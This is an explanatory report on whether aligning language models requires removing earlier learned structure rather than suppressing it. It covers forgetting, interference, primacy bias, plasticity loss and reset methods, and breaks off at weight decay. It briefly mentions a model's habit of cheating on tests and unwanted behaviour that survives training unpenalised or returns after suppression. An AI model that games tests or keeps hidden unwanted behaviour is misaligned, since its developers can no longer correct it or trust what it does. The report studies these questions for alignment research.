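# When aligning an AI model requires removing what it has learned

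## How trained behaviour persists, and the argument for removing some of it

Alignment means getting an AI model to behave as its developers and users intend. Developers do most of this work late, by further training a model that has already learned a great deal. Nearly all their methods add something, such as more examples of good answers or more reward for acceptable conduct. The earlier learning stays in the model during this training, and some of it may be habits, skills or facts that once helped the model do well in training but that nobody wants any longer. Whether adding is enough in such cases, or some of the old learning must be removed, depends first on what training changes in a model and what it leaves unchanged.

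### What each stage of training does to the weights

A language model is a neural network: a long series of simple arithmetic operations that turns a text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The numbers that fix those operations are its weights, or parameters, and a current model has billions of them. Facts, skills and manners all sit in the same weights, with no separate store for each. Training repeats one small step. It scores the model's output with a loss, a number that is high when the output is bad, works out which way each weight would have to move to lower the loss, and moves every weight slightly that way:

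$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\theta$ is all the weights, $\nabla L$ is the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each weight) and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The old weights appear on the right-hand side, so each step starts from the weights the last one produced. Each stage of training likewise starts from the weights the previous stage produced.

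Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next in a text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full recipe for a family of open models. They were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, then on 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. For the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, this took about 47 days, most of them on 1,024 graphics processors. All the later stages together took about nine days. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text well but follows instructions badly.

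Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same kind of loss and changes the data to prompts paired with good answers, so that the model learns to imitate them. Many developers then add preference tuning. In its common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), training raises the probability of the better of two answers relative to the worse. Reinforcement learning (RL) works differently again, because the model writes the answers itself. A checker or a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The push on a single weight $\theta_i$ is an average over the model's own answers:

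$$g_i = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r(x))\;\partial_i \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\bar r(x)$ is the average score for that prompt, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer. An answer that the model never writes never enters the average. As *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage, puts it, RL reshapes the attempts a model already makes and cannot reinforce one it never makes. So RL relies on the earlier stages to have made the wanted behaviour at least occasional. By the same arithmetic, a bad behaviour that never shows itself during training never gets a penalty.

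The Olmo results illustrate how much the starting point matters. An intermediate 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.3 over ten benchmarks after SFT. More SFT, on answers from a larger model, lowered the average to 64.5. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that those answers were weaker than the ones the model had already learned from. Yet using the same answers in DPO, as the preferred answer in each pair, raised the average to 72.9. In a separate comparison, RL reached 74.1 starting from the DPO model and 71.9 starting from the SFT model, though with only one run of each.

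Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after each training stage. RL, in which they include DPO, left between 68.5% and 96% of parameters unchanged, while SFT left only 6–15% unchanged. Some parameters only appeared unchanged because developers usually store weights in a 16-bit format, which rounds away very small relative changes. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, recounted with a test that suits this format and found 36–92% of stored weights unchanged after RL and 0.6–18.8% after SFT. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparent lack of change under RL disappeared. RL therefore moves most weights very little, but it is too strong to say that it leaves most of a network alone. Zhu and colleagues also found that, for a given starting model,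 the visible changes occur in much the same places even when the data and the RL algorithm differ.

Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, offer an explanation that bears on everything that follows. They prove that the push on a weight obeys

$$|g_i| \le (\text{scale of the training signal}) \times \sqrt{F_i}$$

where $F_i$, the Fisher value, measures how sensitive the probabilities of the model's own answers are to a small change in that weight. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters learning mathematics by RL, training only the 5% of weights with the highest initial $F_i$ recovered 98.8% of the gain from training all of them. The bound has a plain consequence for unwanted behaviour. If some weights have almost no effect on the answers to the training prompts, RL on those prompts will hardly correct them, whatever they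 do elsewhere. This is a statement about one step, and small pushes can add up over thousands of steps, so it makes persistence likely without guaranteeing it.

### Capability, disposition and representation

A capability is something a model can do with a suitable prompt or a little training, while a disposition is what it tends to do unprompted. Two models may be equally able to pass a programming test fairly, yet one may tend to cheat. Much of alignment training targets dispositions, but it sometimes targets a capability, as when developers want a model to be unable to help with a weapon however a user phrases the request.

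A third term is "representation". As a network processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, and a representation is a pattern in those numbers that encodes something about the text, such as its language or topic. Later layers compute with the representation, and the last layer, called the head, turns the result into output. A representation can remain intact after the head stops using it. In this report, "old structure" means whatever earlier training left in the weights that supports a behaviour, a skill or a piece of knowledge, including such representations.

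Test scores are a poor guide to which of these has changed. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) describes models specialised for programming that answer a question about a US president and then add computer code. An automatic grader may miss the answer and mark the response wrong, even though the fact is still in the model and it is the habit of answering plainly that has weakened.

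### Catastrophic forgetting and the trade-off behind it

Most research on old learning starts from the opposite worry, that new training will destroy it. The name for this is catastrophic forgetting, and the literature goes back to work by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen in 1989. The mechanism is easy to see. If training takes a small step to lower the loss on a new task, the loss on an old task changes by roughly

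$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

When the gradients for the old and new tasks point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative and performance on the old task gets worse. The new loss does not penalise this decline. When the gradients are unrelated, their dot product is near zero and the old behaviour stays as it was, which is desirable only if that behaviour is useful rather than harmful.

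*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) lists safety behaviour, robustness and reasoning among the things that fine-tuning can degrade. According to *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), later training can quickly weaken or reverse the effects of safety fine-tuning, but post-training behaviour lasts longer if developers mix some of the relevant data into pretraining. The experiments behind this finding used small models, with 135 million parameters. If the finding holds more widely, it complicates alignment, because unwanted behaviour that a model learned in pretraining would also be more resistant to later training.

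The standard remedy is replay, which mixes old data in with the new. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes replay for a model built on the open Nemotron 3 Super, using both the original post-training data and text that the unmodified model had generated. A survey, *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026), groups replay with three other families of methods for protecting what a model already has: constraints added to the training objective, separate or extra capacity for new tasks, and limits on the directions in which the weights can change.

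To measure how much models forget in practice, Harmon and colleagues tracked individual questions, because remembering one president does not make up for forgetting another. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and wrongly after it, then subtracted the number expected from lucky guessing. Across almost 30 combinations of model and training, forgetting was mostly low to moderate, which is milder than the older literature would suggest. The larger losses were in cultural and factual knowledge. They add that even these figures may partly reflect a failure to draw out knowledge the model still has.

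In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that does worse on old tasks has lost the representations it learned for them. They trained language models on a sequence of classification tasks and measured performance on the earlier ones at different points in the network. Forgetting often looked severe when measured through the model's own classification head. Most of the loss disappeared when they froze the rest of the network and trained a new classifier on its representations. A third measure, which used no classifier and tested only how well the representations still separated the categories, fell in between. For methods that used replay or similar protection, retraining the head alone closed 96–99% of the gap to a model that had learned all the tasks together. For plain sequential training, it closed about three quarters.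 These experiments used labelling tasks and mostly small models, so they are far removed from a chat model's conduct, but they show that a model's output can change while much of the old structure remains.

A trade-off between stability and plasticity underlies forgetting. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) defines stability as the ability to retain performance on earlier tasks and plasticity as the ability to learn from new data. Kim and colleagues found that better retention in the representations went with smaller gains from new tasks (an average correlation of −0.74, and negative in all 150 of their related analyses). They found no consistent relation at the head. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a similar trade-off between two training methods. When a model with 3 billion parameters was trained to answer science questions,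 SFT learned faster than RL but disrupted more of the model's original internal circuits.

It is right to treat the loss of most learning as damage, but researchers' definitions allow exceptions. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) distinguishes stability from immutability, and counts a decline as a failure of stability only if the affected ability "remains useful". Stability therefore doesn't require a model to keep an ability that has become useless or harmful. *Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) separates the loss of earlier information from a justified change of belief, and notes that a learner can hold on to outdated beliefs and still perform well.

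### The argument for removal

The argument for removal depends on distinguishing it from suppression. Suppressing a behaviour stops it from appearing in the model's outputs but leaves the structure behind it in place. Removing the behaviour eliminates that structure too, so that regaining it would take about as much training as learning it afresh.

1. Some old structure conflicts with what developers now want from a model, and slows or blocks the learning of it.
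2. Further training tends to suppress that structure without removing it.
3. A behaviour that training has only suppressed can return, or its structure can keep acting on what the model does.
4. Confining the old behaviour to certain conditions does not always do as well as removing it.
5. Developers can remove the structure at a cost below the benefit.

Therefore some alignment requires removal.

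Premise 1 gives one reason for removal, and premises 2 and 3 give another. Either reason can hold without the other. Old structure might badly slow the new learning but disappear once that learning succeeds, leaving nothing to come back. Or a model might learn the new behaviour at once while the old one stays intact underneath. The second reason needs only the first half of premise 1, that the old structure conflicts with what developers want. It doesn't require the old structure to obstruct new learning.

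A coding model may still write a library call that the library's maintainers have withdrawn. The first reason for removing the habit applies if it slows the model in learning the replacement. The second applies if the model learns the replacement quickly but returns to the old call in an unfamiliar file or after more fine-tuning. Programmers who maintain older projects may still need the old call, so restricting when the model uses it could be better for them than removing it.

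Premises 4 and 5 are as necessary to the argument as the first three, because a developer who can easily contain a behaviour has no need to remove it. When the same weights serve many purposes, removing one ability may damage others. Retraining from scratch without the data that taught the behaviour avoids this problem, but for a model like the larger Olmo it means repeating those 47 days of training. The conclusion is only that some alignment requires removal, so a single case would be enough to establish it, but all the premises must be true of that case. Evidence that one behaviour survives training, combined with evidence that developers can easily remove a different one, does not establish that any alignment requires removal.

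## When earlier learning blocks later learning

Premise 1 of the argument for removal claims that some old structure in a model conflicts with what developers want, and that this structure also slows or blocks new learning. The first claim is easy to accept, since a habit of cheating on tests is a clear example. The second is empirical, and researchers have studied it under several names that describe different faults. Removing a particular memory or strategy would fix only some of those faults.

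### Four kinds of interference

The coding model that learned a library call the maintainers have since withdrawn can have two problems learning the replacement. One is proactive interference, a term from the psychology of memory, in which the old answer competes with the new one. The prompt brings up the withdrawn call, and the replacement has to displace it. The other is negative transfer, in which old features, rather than a single old answer, interfere with new learning. The model may have learned that this library's functions change a list in place, and so misread every example of a replacement that returns a new list. *Reset & Distill* (2024), which deals with simulated robots, gives the usual test for negative transfer, which is whether a network with earlier training ends up worse at the new task than one that learns the task from scratch.

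Primacy bias is overfitting to the first data, whatever they contained, so badly that the learner cannot benefit from later data. Loss of plasticity is broader still, because the network has become worse at learning new things in general. *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) uses a working definition in which a network has lost plasticity if further training improves it less effectively than it would improve a newly initialised network.

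Only proactive interference and negative transfer involve something specific that should be removed, such as the withdrawn call or the assumption about lists. With primacy bias and lost plasticity, the early data may have been good, but the network has become less able to learn. Researchers often treat these problems as the same or overlapping. Maheshwari and colleagues, for instance, treat primacy bias as one facet of plasticity loss. But the distinction matters in practice. In *Reset & Distill*, methods designed to restore plasticity did not fully cure negative transfer between robotic manipulation tasks.

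### How a favoured strategy slows the learning of a better one

Proactive interference in reinforcement learning is simple enough to calculate. Suppose a model has two ways of solving a kind of problem. The old strategy earns an average reward of 0.6 and the better one earns 1. The model picks the better one with probability $p$, which depends on the difference $d$ between the two strategies' logits (the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities):

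$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}},\qquad J = p\cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot 0.6,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial d}=p(1-p)\,(1-0.6)$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, and its slope determines how strongly training pushes $d$ towards the better strategy. If the model picks the old strategy 99% of the time, the slope is $0.01\times0.99\times0.4$, or about 0.004. If it picks each strategy half the time, the slope is 0.1. Learning is about 25 times slower from the 99% start, although the reward gap is the same.

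Most of the delay comes at the beginning. With exact gradients and a learning rate of 1, the model takes about 270 steps to raise the probability of the better strategy from 1% to 50%, and the first 237 or so raise it only to 10%. If the probability starts at 0.1%, reaching 50% takes about 2,500 steps.

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, analyse the same effect for a policy with many options. They attribute it to RL learning from the model's own answers, which makes the size of each answer's update scale with that answer's probability. If two answers are both correct, the more likely one gains more.

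Current algorithms reduce the effect a little. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training divides the difference between each answer's reward and the group average by the group's standard deviation, which gives a rare success more weight. In the example above, groups of eight answers reduce the slowdown from 25-fold to about 18-fold, and very large groups would reduce it to about fivefold. But when the model uses the better strategy in only 1% of answers, about 92% of groups of eight contain no example of it, and the model learns nothing about the strategy from those groups.

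RL is slow here because the model is confident in the old strategy, so reducing that confidence would help as much as deleting the strategy. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem. When a model learns from a demonstration of the better strategy, the slope of $\log p$ with respect to $d$ is $1-p$, which is 0.99 when the better strategy starts at 1%. A developer who can write demonstrations can therefore use them to raise the better strategy to 10% and leave the rest to RL, without removing anything. The old strategy is a serious obstacle mainly when nobody can supply demonstrations, as when developers use RL to find solutions that nobody has written down.

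### Warm starts, primacy bias and lost plasticity

Experiments on smaller networks show that earlier training can do lasting harm, but mostly of the general sort. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) asked whether a developer who receives more data should continue training the existing network or start again. They trained an 18-layer image classifier on a random half of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, and then continued training it on all of them. For comparison, they trained an identical network on all the images from a random start.

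Both networks fitted the training images equally well. On images held back for testing, the continued or "warm-started" network scored 51.7% to the other network's 56.2% with one optimiser, and 74.4% to 78.0% with another. On the harder CIFAR-100, the scores with the second optimiser were 35.0% and 41.4%, while on an easy set of house numbers the gap almost disappeared. Warm-starting did not significantly harm logistic regression, a simple model whose loss has no separate valleys for training to get stuck in.

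A few passes over the first half of the data were enough to do damage. Ash and Adams did find learning rates and batch sizes that closed the gap, but those runs took about as long as starting again. The networks that did well also ended up with weights that bore little relation to the ones they had started from, which suggests that they caught up by forgetting the first round. This is evidence that forgetting can help, but it doesn't show that anything in particular the networks had learned was harmful, because the first half was a random sample of the same pictures and contained nothing outdated.

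Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) named the effect in RL in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to make a simulated four-legged robot run. After the agent had collected 100 data points, they updated it 100,000 times on those alone, which they call heavy priming, and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered almost a million data points later.

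An RL agent collects its own data, so it may fail like this because it did not explore enough to find anything worth learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) raises this possibility and tests it on an agent that performed badly because it made nine updates for every step it took. Nikishin and colleagues trained a copy with fresh weights on the agent's stored data, and the copy quickly approached the best possible performance. The data were therefore good enough, but the old network could not learn from them.

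Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested far longer sequences of tasks in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They trained a network to distinguish one pair of categories after another from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so later tasks were no harder than earlier ones. The network classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did little better than a linear model, and with some learning rates it did worse.

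In a second experiment, a network learned the categories of CIFAR-100 five at a time while still training on the old ones. Up to about 40 categories, it did better than a network retrained from scratch. After that it fell behind, and with all 100 categories its accuracy was 5% lower. In another experiment, a simulated ant was trained to walk. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every episode.

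Most benchmarks for loss of plasticity switch tasks abruptly, and *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) warns that this may exaggerate the problem. But abrupt switches can't be the whole explanation, because the ant's performance collapsed on ground that never changed. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* measured loss of plasticity in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters. Its main experiment trained them on eight languages in rotation and tested after each round how efficiently a copy could learn Vietnamese. Three of the smaller models also trained on a steady mixture of all eight languages, with no abrupt switches, and they declined as well.

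In the larger models, the earlier languages at first made Vietnamese easier to learn and only later made it harder. The larger the model, the more rounds it took for this harm to appear. Extrapolating the fitted curve from 314 million to 7 billion parameters puts the onset at about 9 trillion tokens, well beyond the 5.9 trillion used to pretrain Olmo 3. That is a long extrapolation, but it gives no reason to think that ordinary pretraining leaves a model of that size unable to learn. In the same experiments, none of the suspected causes (growing weights, inactive units and malfunctioning attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between tokens) consistently tracked the decline, so no known piece of old structure explains it.

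### Evidence from post-training

For a language model, the practical risk is that one stage of post-training can make the next less effective. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics for either 2 or 32 passes over the data, then gave both versions the same RL. RL raised the average score of the 2-pass version from 9.1 to 17.0, but raised that of the over-trained 32-pass version only from 10.0 to 14.9, so choosing the version with the higher score before RL would have meant choosing the worse starting point.

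The over-trained version had become almost certain of each next token. Its average entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities, was 0.024, compared with 0.184 for the other version. This only partly fits the two-strategy calculation, in which a near-certain choice hardly responds to reward. The calculation predicts small gradients, but the over-trained version had larger gradients than the other, and its weights still changed less.

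In a second test, with an 8-billion-parameter model handling simulated customer requests, over-training lowered the final score on retail tasks from 78.3 to 70.3 but raised it on airline tasks from 16.1 to 19.9.

In *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the heavy-priming test on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it 200 times on one small batch of preference data, then on the rest in the normal way, using DPO. Its performance in mathematics never recovered. The test shows that a language model can suffer from primacy bias, but not how often one does, because no developer would train a model this way on purpose.

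In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) make the bolder claim that ordinary pretraining holds back reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong. They use "primacy bias" loosely to mean a model's reliance on what it learned in pretraining, which is closer to negative transfer.

They began with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, so that they could control the pretraining as well as the RL. They first trained a network on unequal numbers of each digit, with the frequency of the $i$-th most common digit proportional to $i^{-\beta}$. At $\beta=1.2$, the most common digit appears about 16 times as often as the rarest. They then applied RL, with a reward of 1 for naming the digit correctly, on data that favoured the common digits, favoured the rare ones or contained every digit equally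 often.

Their main measure was coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability $q$ each time, the chance is

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1-(1-q)^k$$

A method that works 1% of the time has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts, so coverage detects abilities that a single attempt would nearly always miss.

Coverage did not shrink when RL started from random weights, but when RL started from the pretrained network, coverage shrank on the common-digit and equal data. On the rare-digit data, it rose at first, then fell as the network forgot the common digits. The more unequal the pretraining, the longer RL took to master the rare digits and the fewer weights it changed.

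Because the experimenters set the pretraining themselves, this is the most direct evidence here that earlier learning can slow later RL, but it does not establish the mechanism. Unequal pretraining left the network with features that fit the rare digits less well, which would be negative transfer. It presumably also made the network unlikely to guess those digits, which is the effect in the two-strategy calculation.

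For large models, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues argue that RL works in a "lazy" regime, where the network's output is nearly a linear function of the change in its weights:

$$f_\theta(x)\approx f_{\theta_0}(x)+\nabla f_{\theta_0}(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the weights before RL. Where the approximation holds, training reweights the features the network already has and builds hardly any new ones, so the network will be slow to learn a task that those features suit badly.

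They tested the approximation on published models by measuring its KL divergence from the real model, which is zero when the two give identical probabilities. The divergence was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models after RL, and 12.7 and 17.9 for two models after SFT. These figures are good evidence that RL leaves old features in place, but they don't show whether those features obstruct anything. This is because the approximation is bound to be close when weights change very little, and the recount by Zhu and colleagues in the previous section tied much of the apparent lack of change under RL to low learning rates.

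The obstruction should show up on hard problems. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues sorted mathematics problems by how often a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved them after RL, dropped those it never solved, and trained separate copies on each level of difficulty. Copies trained only on the hardest problems barely improved on them. But the model may seldom solve these problems because it lacks a skill, rather than because an old habit gets in the way.

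The coverage figures are more informative. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the original model solved 68.8% within 128 attempts. Training on all the problems lowered this to 67.9% and training on easy ones lowered it to 66.4%, while training on hard ones raised it to 69.9%. On another benchmark, Minerva, all three kinds of training lowered coverage, from 53.9% to 53.0% with hard problems and to about 49% with the others. A Llama model of similar size lost coverage on OlympiadBench even with hard problems, from 61.0% to 57.8%, and fell to 50.4% with the full set. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of about a point mean little and the larger falls are stronger evidence.

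The slowness on hard problems was temporary. As training on them continued from 512 to 2,048 steps, the Qwen model solved more and more problems that the original model could not, and it gradually forgot easier ones. More training can therefore overcome this kind of block without a separate step to remove earlier learning, though the model also loses some useful learning.

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, by several of the same researchers, describes how the gradient arithmetic behind catastrophic forgetting also operates between problems within RL. Rewarding a correct answer to one problem can make a correct answer to another less likely, which Nguyen, La and colleagues call negative interference. They tracked the original models' correct solutions and found that RL made those solutions steadily less probable. For a Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, success on Minerva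 in a single attempt rose from 16.8% to 24.0%, while success within 256 attempts fell from 70.7% to 65.1%. However, a 7-billion-parameter version gained coverage on one set of competition problems.

Most of this is harm that new learning does to old, the reverse of premise 1, but one finding does bear on the premise. The Qwen model solved some problems by writing code and others by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language had the higher success rate on the training problems, and during RL the model came to use it almost everywhere. On Minerva, where code had been more accurate, performance got worse on the problems that suited code. This resembles the two-strategy calculation, except that each strategy was better for some problems, so removing the dominant one would have been a mistake. Choosing different training problems and adding a penalty for forgetting brought coverage on Minerva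 back to 68.8% without removing either strategy.

### When old learning helps

Earlier learning usually makes later learning easier, and fine-tuning depends on this. Ash and Adams note that their result is consistent with the known benefits of pretraining when data for the later task are scarce. Data are usually scarce in this sense in alignment, where the later stages are small compared with pretraining. In the experiments of Dohare and colleagues, too, the network with earlier training did better than one trained from scratch until it had learned about 40 categories.

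Earlier learning can help even when a new task reverses the correct answers. Elpelt, Eppler and colleagues (2024), in *'Reusers' and 'Unlearners' display distinct effects of forgetting on reversal learning*, trained 16 mice to respond to one sound and ignore another. After a pause of 2 or 16 days, they tested the animals' memory and then reversed the rule. On average, the mice that had forgotten most learned the reversed rule more slowly. This is probably because the two rules share most of their structure, since the animal must still tell the same two sounds apart and only the responses are swapped. Some mice, however, gained nothing from having learned the first rule.

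Elpelt and colleagues found the same division in small recurrent networks, which process a signal step by step. They imitated forgetting by shuffling a fraction of the weights after the first task. In most networks, which they call "Reusers", more shuffling meant slower learning of the reversed task. In a minority, the "Unlearners", shuffling had a weak relation to learning speed or none. The networks differed only in the weights that training had produced from their initial ones, so the same conflict between old and new answers can require different treatment in different networks. The label "Unlearner" also covers networks that did not benefit from the old solution but were not necessarily held back by it.

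The similarity between tasks also matters. In *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022) trained small two-layer networks on two tasks in succession and varied how similar the tasks were. When the tasks were nearly identical, the networks reused the units that had learned the first one. When the tasks were unrelated, the networks used idle units and left the old ones mostly unchanged. When the similarity was intermediate, the networks partly reshaped the old units, which caused the most forgetting. The study measured how much the networks forgot the first task, not how slowly they learned the second, so it only suggests when earlier learning is likely to interfere with later learning.

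A withdrawn library call and its replacement may fall in that middle range, since they have the same purpose and similar arguments but behave differently. Knowing the old call could help the model learn the new one faster, or it could mislead the model. To find out, a developer would have to compare how fast the model learns the replacement when it still knows the old call and when only that knowledge has been removed.

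## Weakening old structure so that new structure can form

Destabilisation means deliberately weakening old structure so that new training can change it. For example, if a model keeps writing a withdrawn library call because it is overconfident, a developer can make the model less certain, or weaken the weights behind the habit, and then train it on the replacement.

Destabilisation can help when old structure blocks new learning, but it leaves the old behaviour in the model, only weaker or less certain. The next training data determine what replaces that behaviour, and if they still reinforce it, the model will learn it again.

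The word comes from research on animal memory. Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux reported in 2000 that rats trained to fear a tone later lost the fear if they heard the tone again and then received a drug that stops the amygdala from making new proteins. Rats that received the drug without hearing the tone again kept the fear. Recall had apparently made a settled memory changeable until the brain stored it again. The analogy doesn't extend to recall in a neural network, because prompting a language model to write the old call changes none of its weights. It also gives no reason to expect selective weakening, and most of the methods below affect everything in the layers they are applied to.

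### Raising the temperature or the learning rate

The mildest method leaves the weights alone. A language model divides its logits by a number called the temperature before it converts them into probabilities, and a higher temperature makes unlikely choices more common. In the two-strategy example, the probability of the better strategy becomes

$$p_T=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the model uses the better strategy 1% of the time, so $d$ is about −4.6. At a temperature of 3, $d/T$ is about −1.5 and the model uses the better strategy about 18% of the time. This increase in temperature reduces the share of groups of eight answers with no example of the better strategy from 92% to 21%.

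How much this speeds up learning depends on the algorithm. If training applies the rewards to the model's ordinary probabilities without correcting for the higher temperature, the average push towards the better strategy is $0.4\times0.18\times0.82$, or about 0.06, which is about 15 times the original 0.004. An algorithm can instead make that correction by weighting each answer by its ordinary probability divided by its probability at the higher temperature. The average push is then 0.004 again, and the only benefit is that fewer groups are wasted.

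Raising the temperature doesn't remove anything the model has learned. The old strategy comes back when the temperature is set back to 1, except where training has changed it in the meantime. But temperature affects every token, not just the choice of strategy. If the only options at each token are the correct one and a slip, and the slip has a 0.1% chance, a temperature of 3 raises that chance to 9%. The chance that a 100-token answer contains no slip then falls from 90% to less than 1 in 10,000. Temperatures this high are therefore useful for thinking about strategies but not for writing long answers.

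Raising the learning rate does act on the weights. With exact gradients, a tenfold increase would cut the time the better strategy takes to climb from 1% to 50% from about 270 steps to 27, though it would not help with groups that contain no example of that strategy. Larger steps also do more damage to any old ability whose gradient opposes the new one. They also keep the weights from settling in narrow valleys of the loss, because gradient descent moves away from the bottom of a valley with curvature $h$ if the learning rate exceeds $2/h$. A high rate thus drives the weights out of finely tuned solutions, whether those are bad habits or useful skills. This fits Ash and Adams's finding that the learning rates that fixed the warm-starting problem also left little trace of the original weights.

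### Resetting and shrinking weights

A reset replaces some weights with fresh random ones. It works best for agents with a replay buffer, a store of past situations, actions and rewards from which the agent draws its training examples. The procedure that Nikishin and colleagues proposed against primacy bias has three steps:

1. Train the agent as usual and store its experience in the buffer.
2. At fixed intervals, give the last layer or layers new random weights, and clear the optimiser's running statistics for them.
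3. Keep the buffer and go straight back to ordinary training.

For Atari games, they reset only the last of five layers. For simulated robots, they reset all three layers of the network every 200,000 steps. Leaving out the best and worst quarters of the results, the robots' average score rose from 501 to 656, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap. For agents that worked from camera images, resetting three of seven layers raised the same average from 569 to 762.

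After a reset, performance dropped but recovered within a few thousand steps. On a task that the agent already learned reliably, it only returned to its earlier level, but on harder tasks it went on to surpass that level. Emptying the buffer at intervals was very harmful, so a reset should discard the learned behaviour but keep the stored experience from which the agent can learn a better one. Resets therefore suit cases where the fault lies in the weights and the data are sound. If the stored experience rewards a bad habit, the agent can learn it again.

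A language model cannot recover from a full reset so easily. Its pretraining text plays the role of the buffer, so resetting the whole network would mean training on that text again.

Shrinking and perturbing, which Ash and Adams devised for warm-started networks, is a partial reset:

$$\theta \leftarrow \lambda\theta + \text{small random noise},\qquad 0<\lambda<1$$

Shrinking has much the same effect as raising the temperature. In a simple network with $L$ layers, no constant terms and units that pass on positive inputs and block negative ones, multiplying every weight by $\lambda$ multiplies the logits by $\lambda^L$. With three layers and $\lambda=0.7$, the logits shrink to about a third of their size. The 1% strategy then has a probability of about 17%, while the ranking of the strategies stays the same. Unlike a higher temperature, this change lasts until training reverses it. The noise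 then blurs the fine detail in the weights. (Language models rescale their signals between layers, so the arithmetic is only a guide for them.)

For language models, Liu and colleagues, who ran the heavy-priming test with DPO, use a version without noise:

$$\theta \leftarrow \alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{start}}$$

A reset moves each weight part of the way back to its value before fine-tuning. This undoes some of the fine-tuning but preserves what the model learned earlier, so it cannot weaken a habit the model had before fine-tuning. The model trained on each batch three times, with a reset before each pass. By default, resets applied only to the matrices that combine the outputs of the attention heads. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 41.7% without resets, 43.6% when resets kept three quarters of each weight's change,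 and 38.3% when they kept none. GSM8K has about 1,300 questions, so the gain of two points could be chance, but the loss from a full reset is less likely to be.

### Forgetting during pretraining

A developer can also prepare a model for later learning by weakening structure throughout pretraining. *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting* (Chen, Marchisio and colleagues, 2023) did this with the embeddings, the table at a model's input that gives each token a list of numbers. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a 12-layer model of an older type than today's chat models, on English text for 125,000 updates. Every 1,000 updates, they replaced the table with random numbers and restarted its optimiser and learning-rate schedule, while the other layers carried on training. The loss jumped after each reset, then fell as the model learned a new table.

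To move the model to another language, they froze the other layers and trained a new table on 5 million tokens of that language. Separately, they taught the other layers a task in English, and then joined the two parts. On XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, average accuracy across the new languages was 62.7%, compared with 53.3% for a model with ordinary pretraining. The average score on XQuAD, a question-answering test, rose from 36.1 to 49.0. Accuracy on XNLI in English fell from 86.1% to 85.1%.

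The forgetting model also adapted faster. After 5,000 updates, it reached 57.8% accuracy on XNLI, while the ordinary model was at 37.2%, close to guessing. The effect varied widely between languages. With forgetting, accuracy rose from 35.3% to 59.7% in Thai but fell from 65.8% to 62.8% in Vietnamese.

These large gains came from the layers outside the embedding table, which repeated resets had trained to work with an unfamiliar table. Chen and colleagues suggest that this kept those layers from relying on shortcuts tied to particular embeddings. The gains did not come from clearing away an old memory that was blocking a new one, because both models lost their English embeddings when they received a new table for each new language. The case was also unusually favourable, because the developers knew in advance which part of the model the new task would replace.

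Weight decay is a gentler and far more common form of forgetting. After each ordinary update, the optimiser also shrinks every weight slightly:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta'_t-\gamma_t\lambda\theta_t$$

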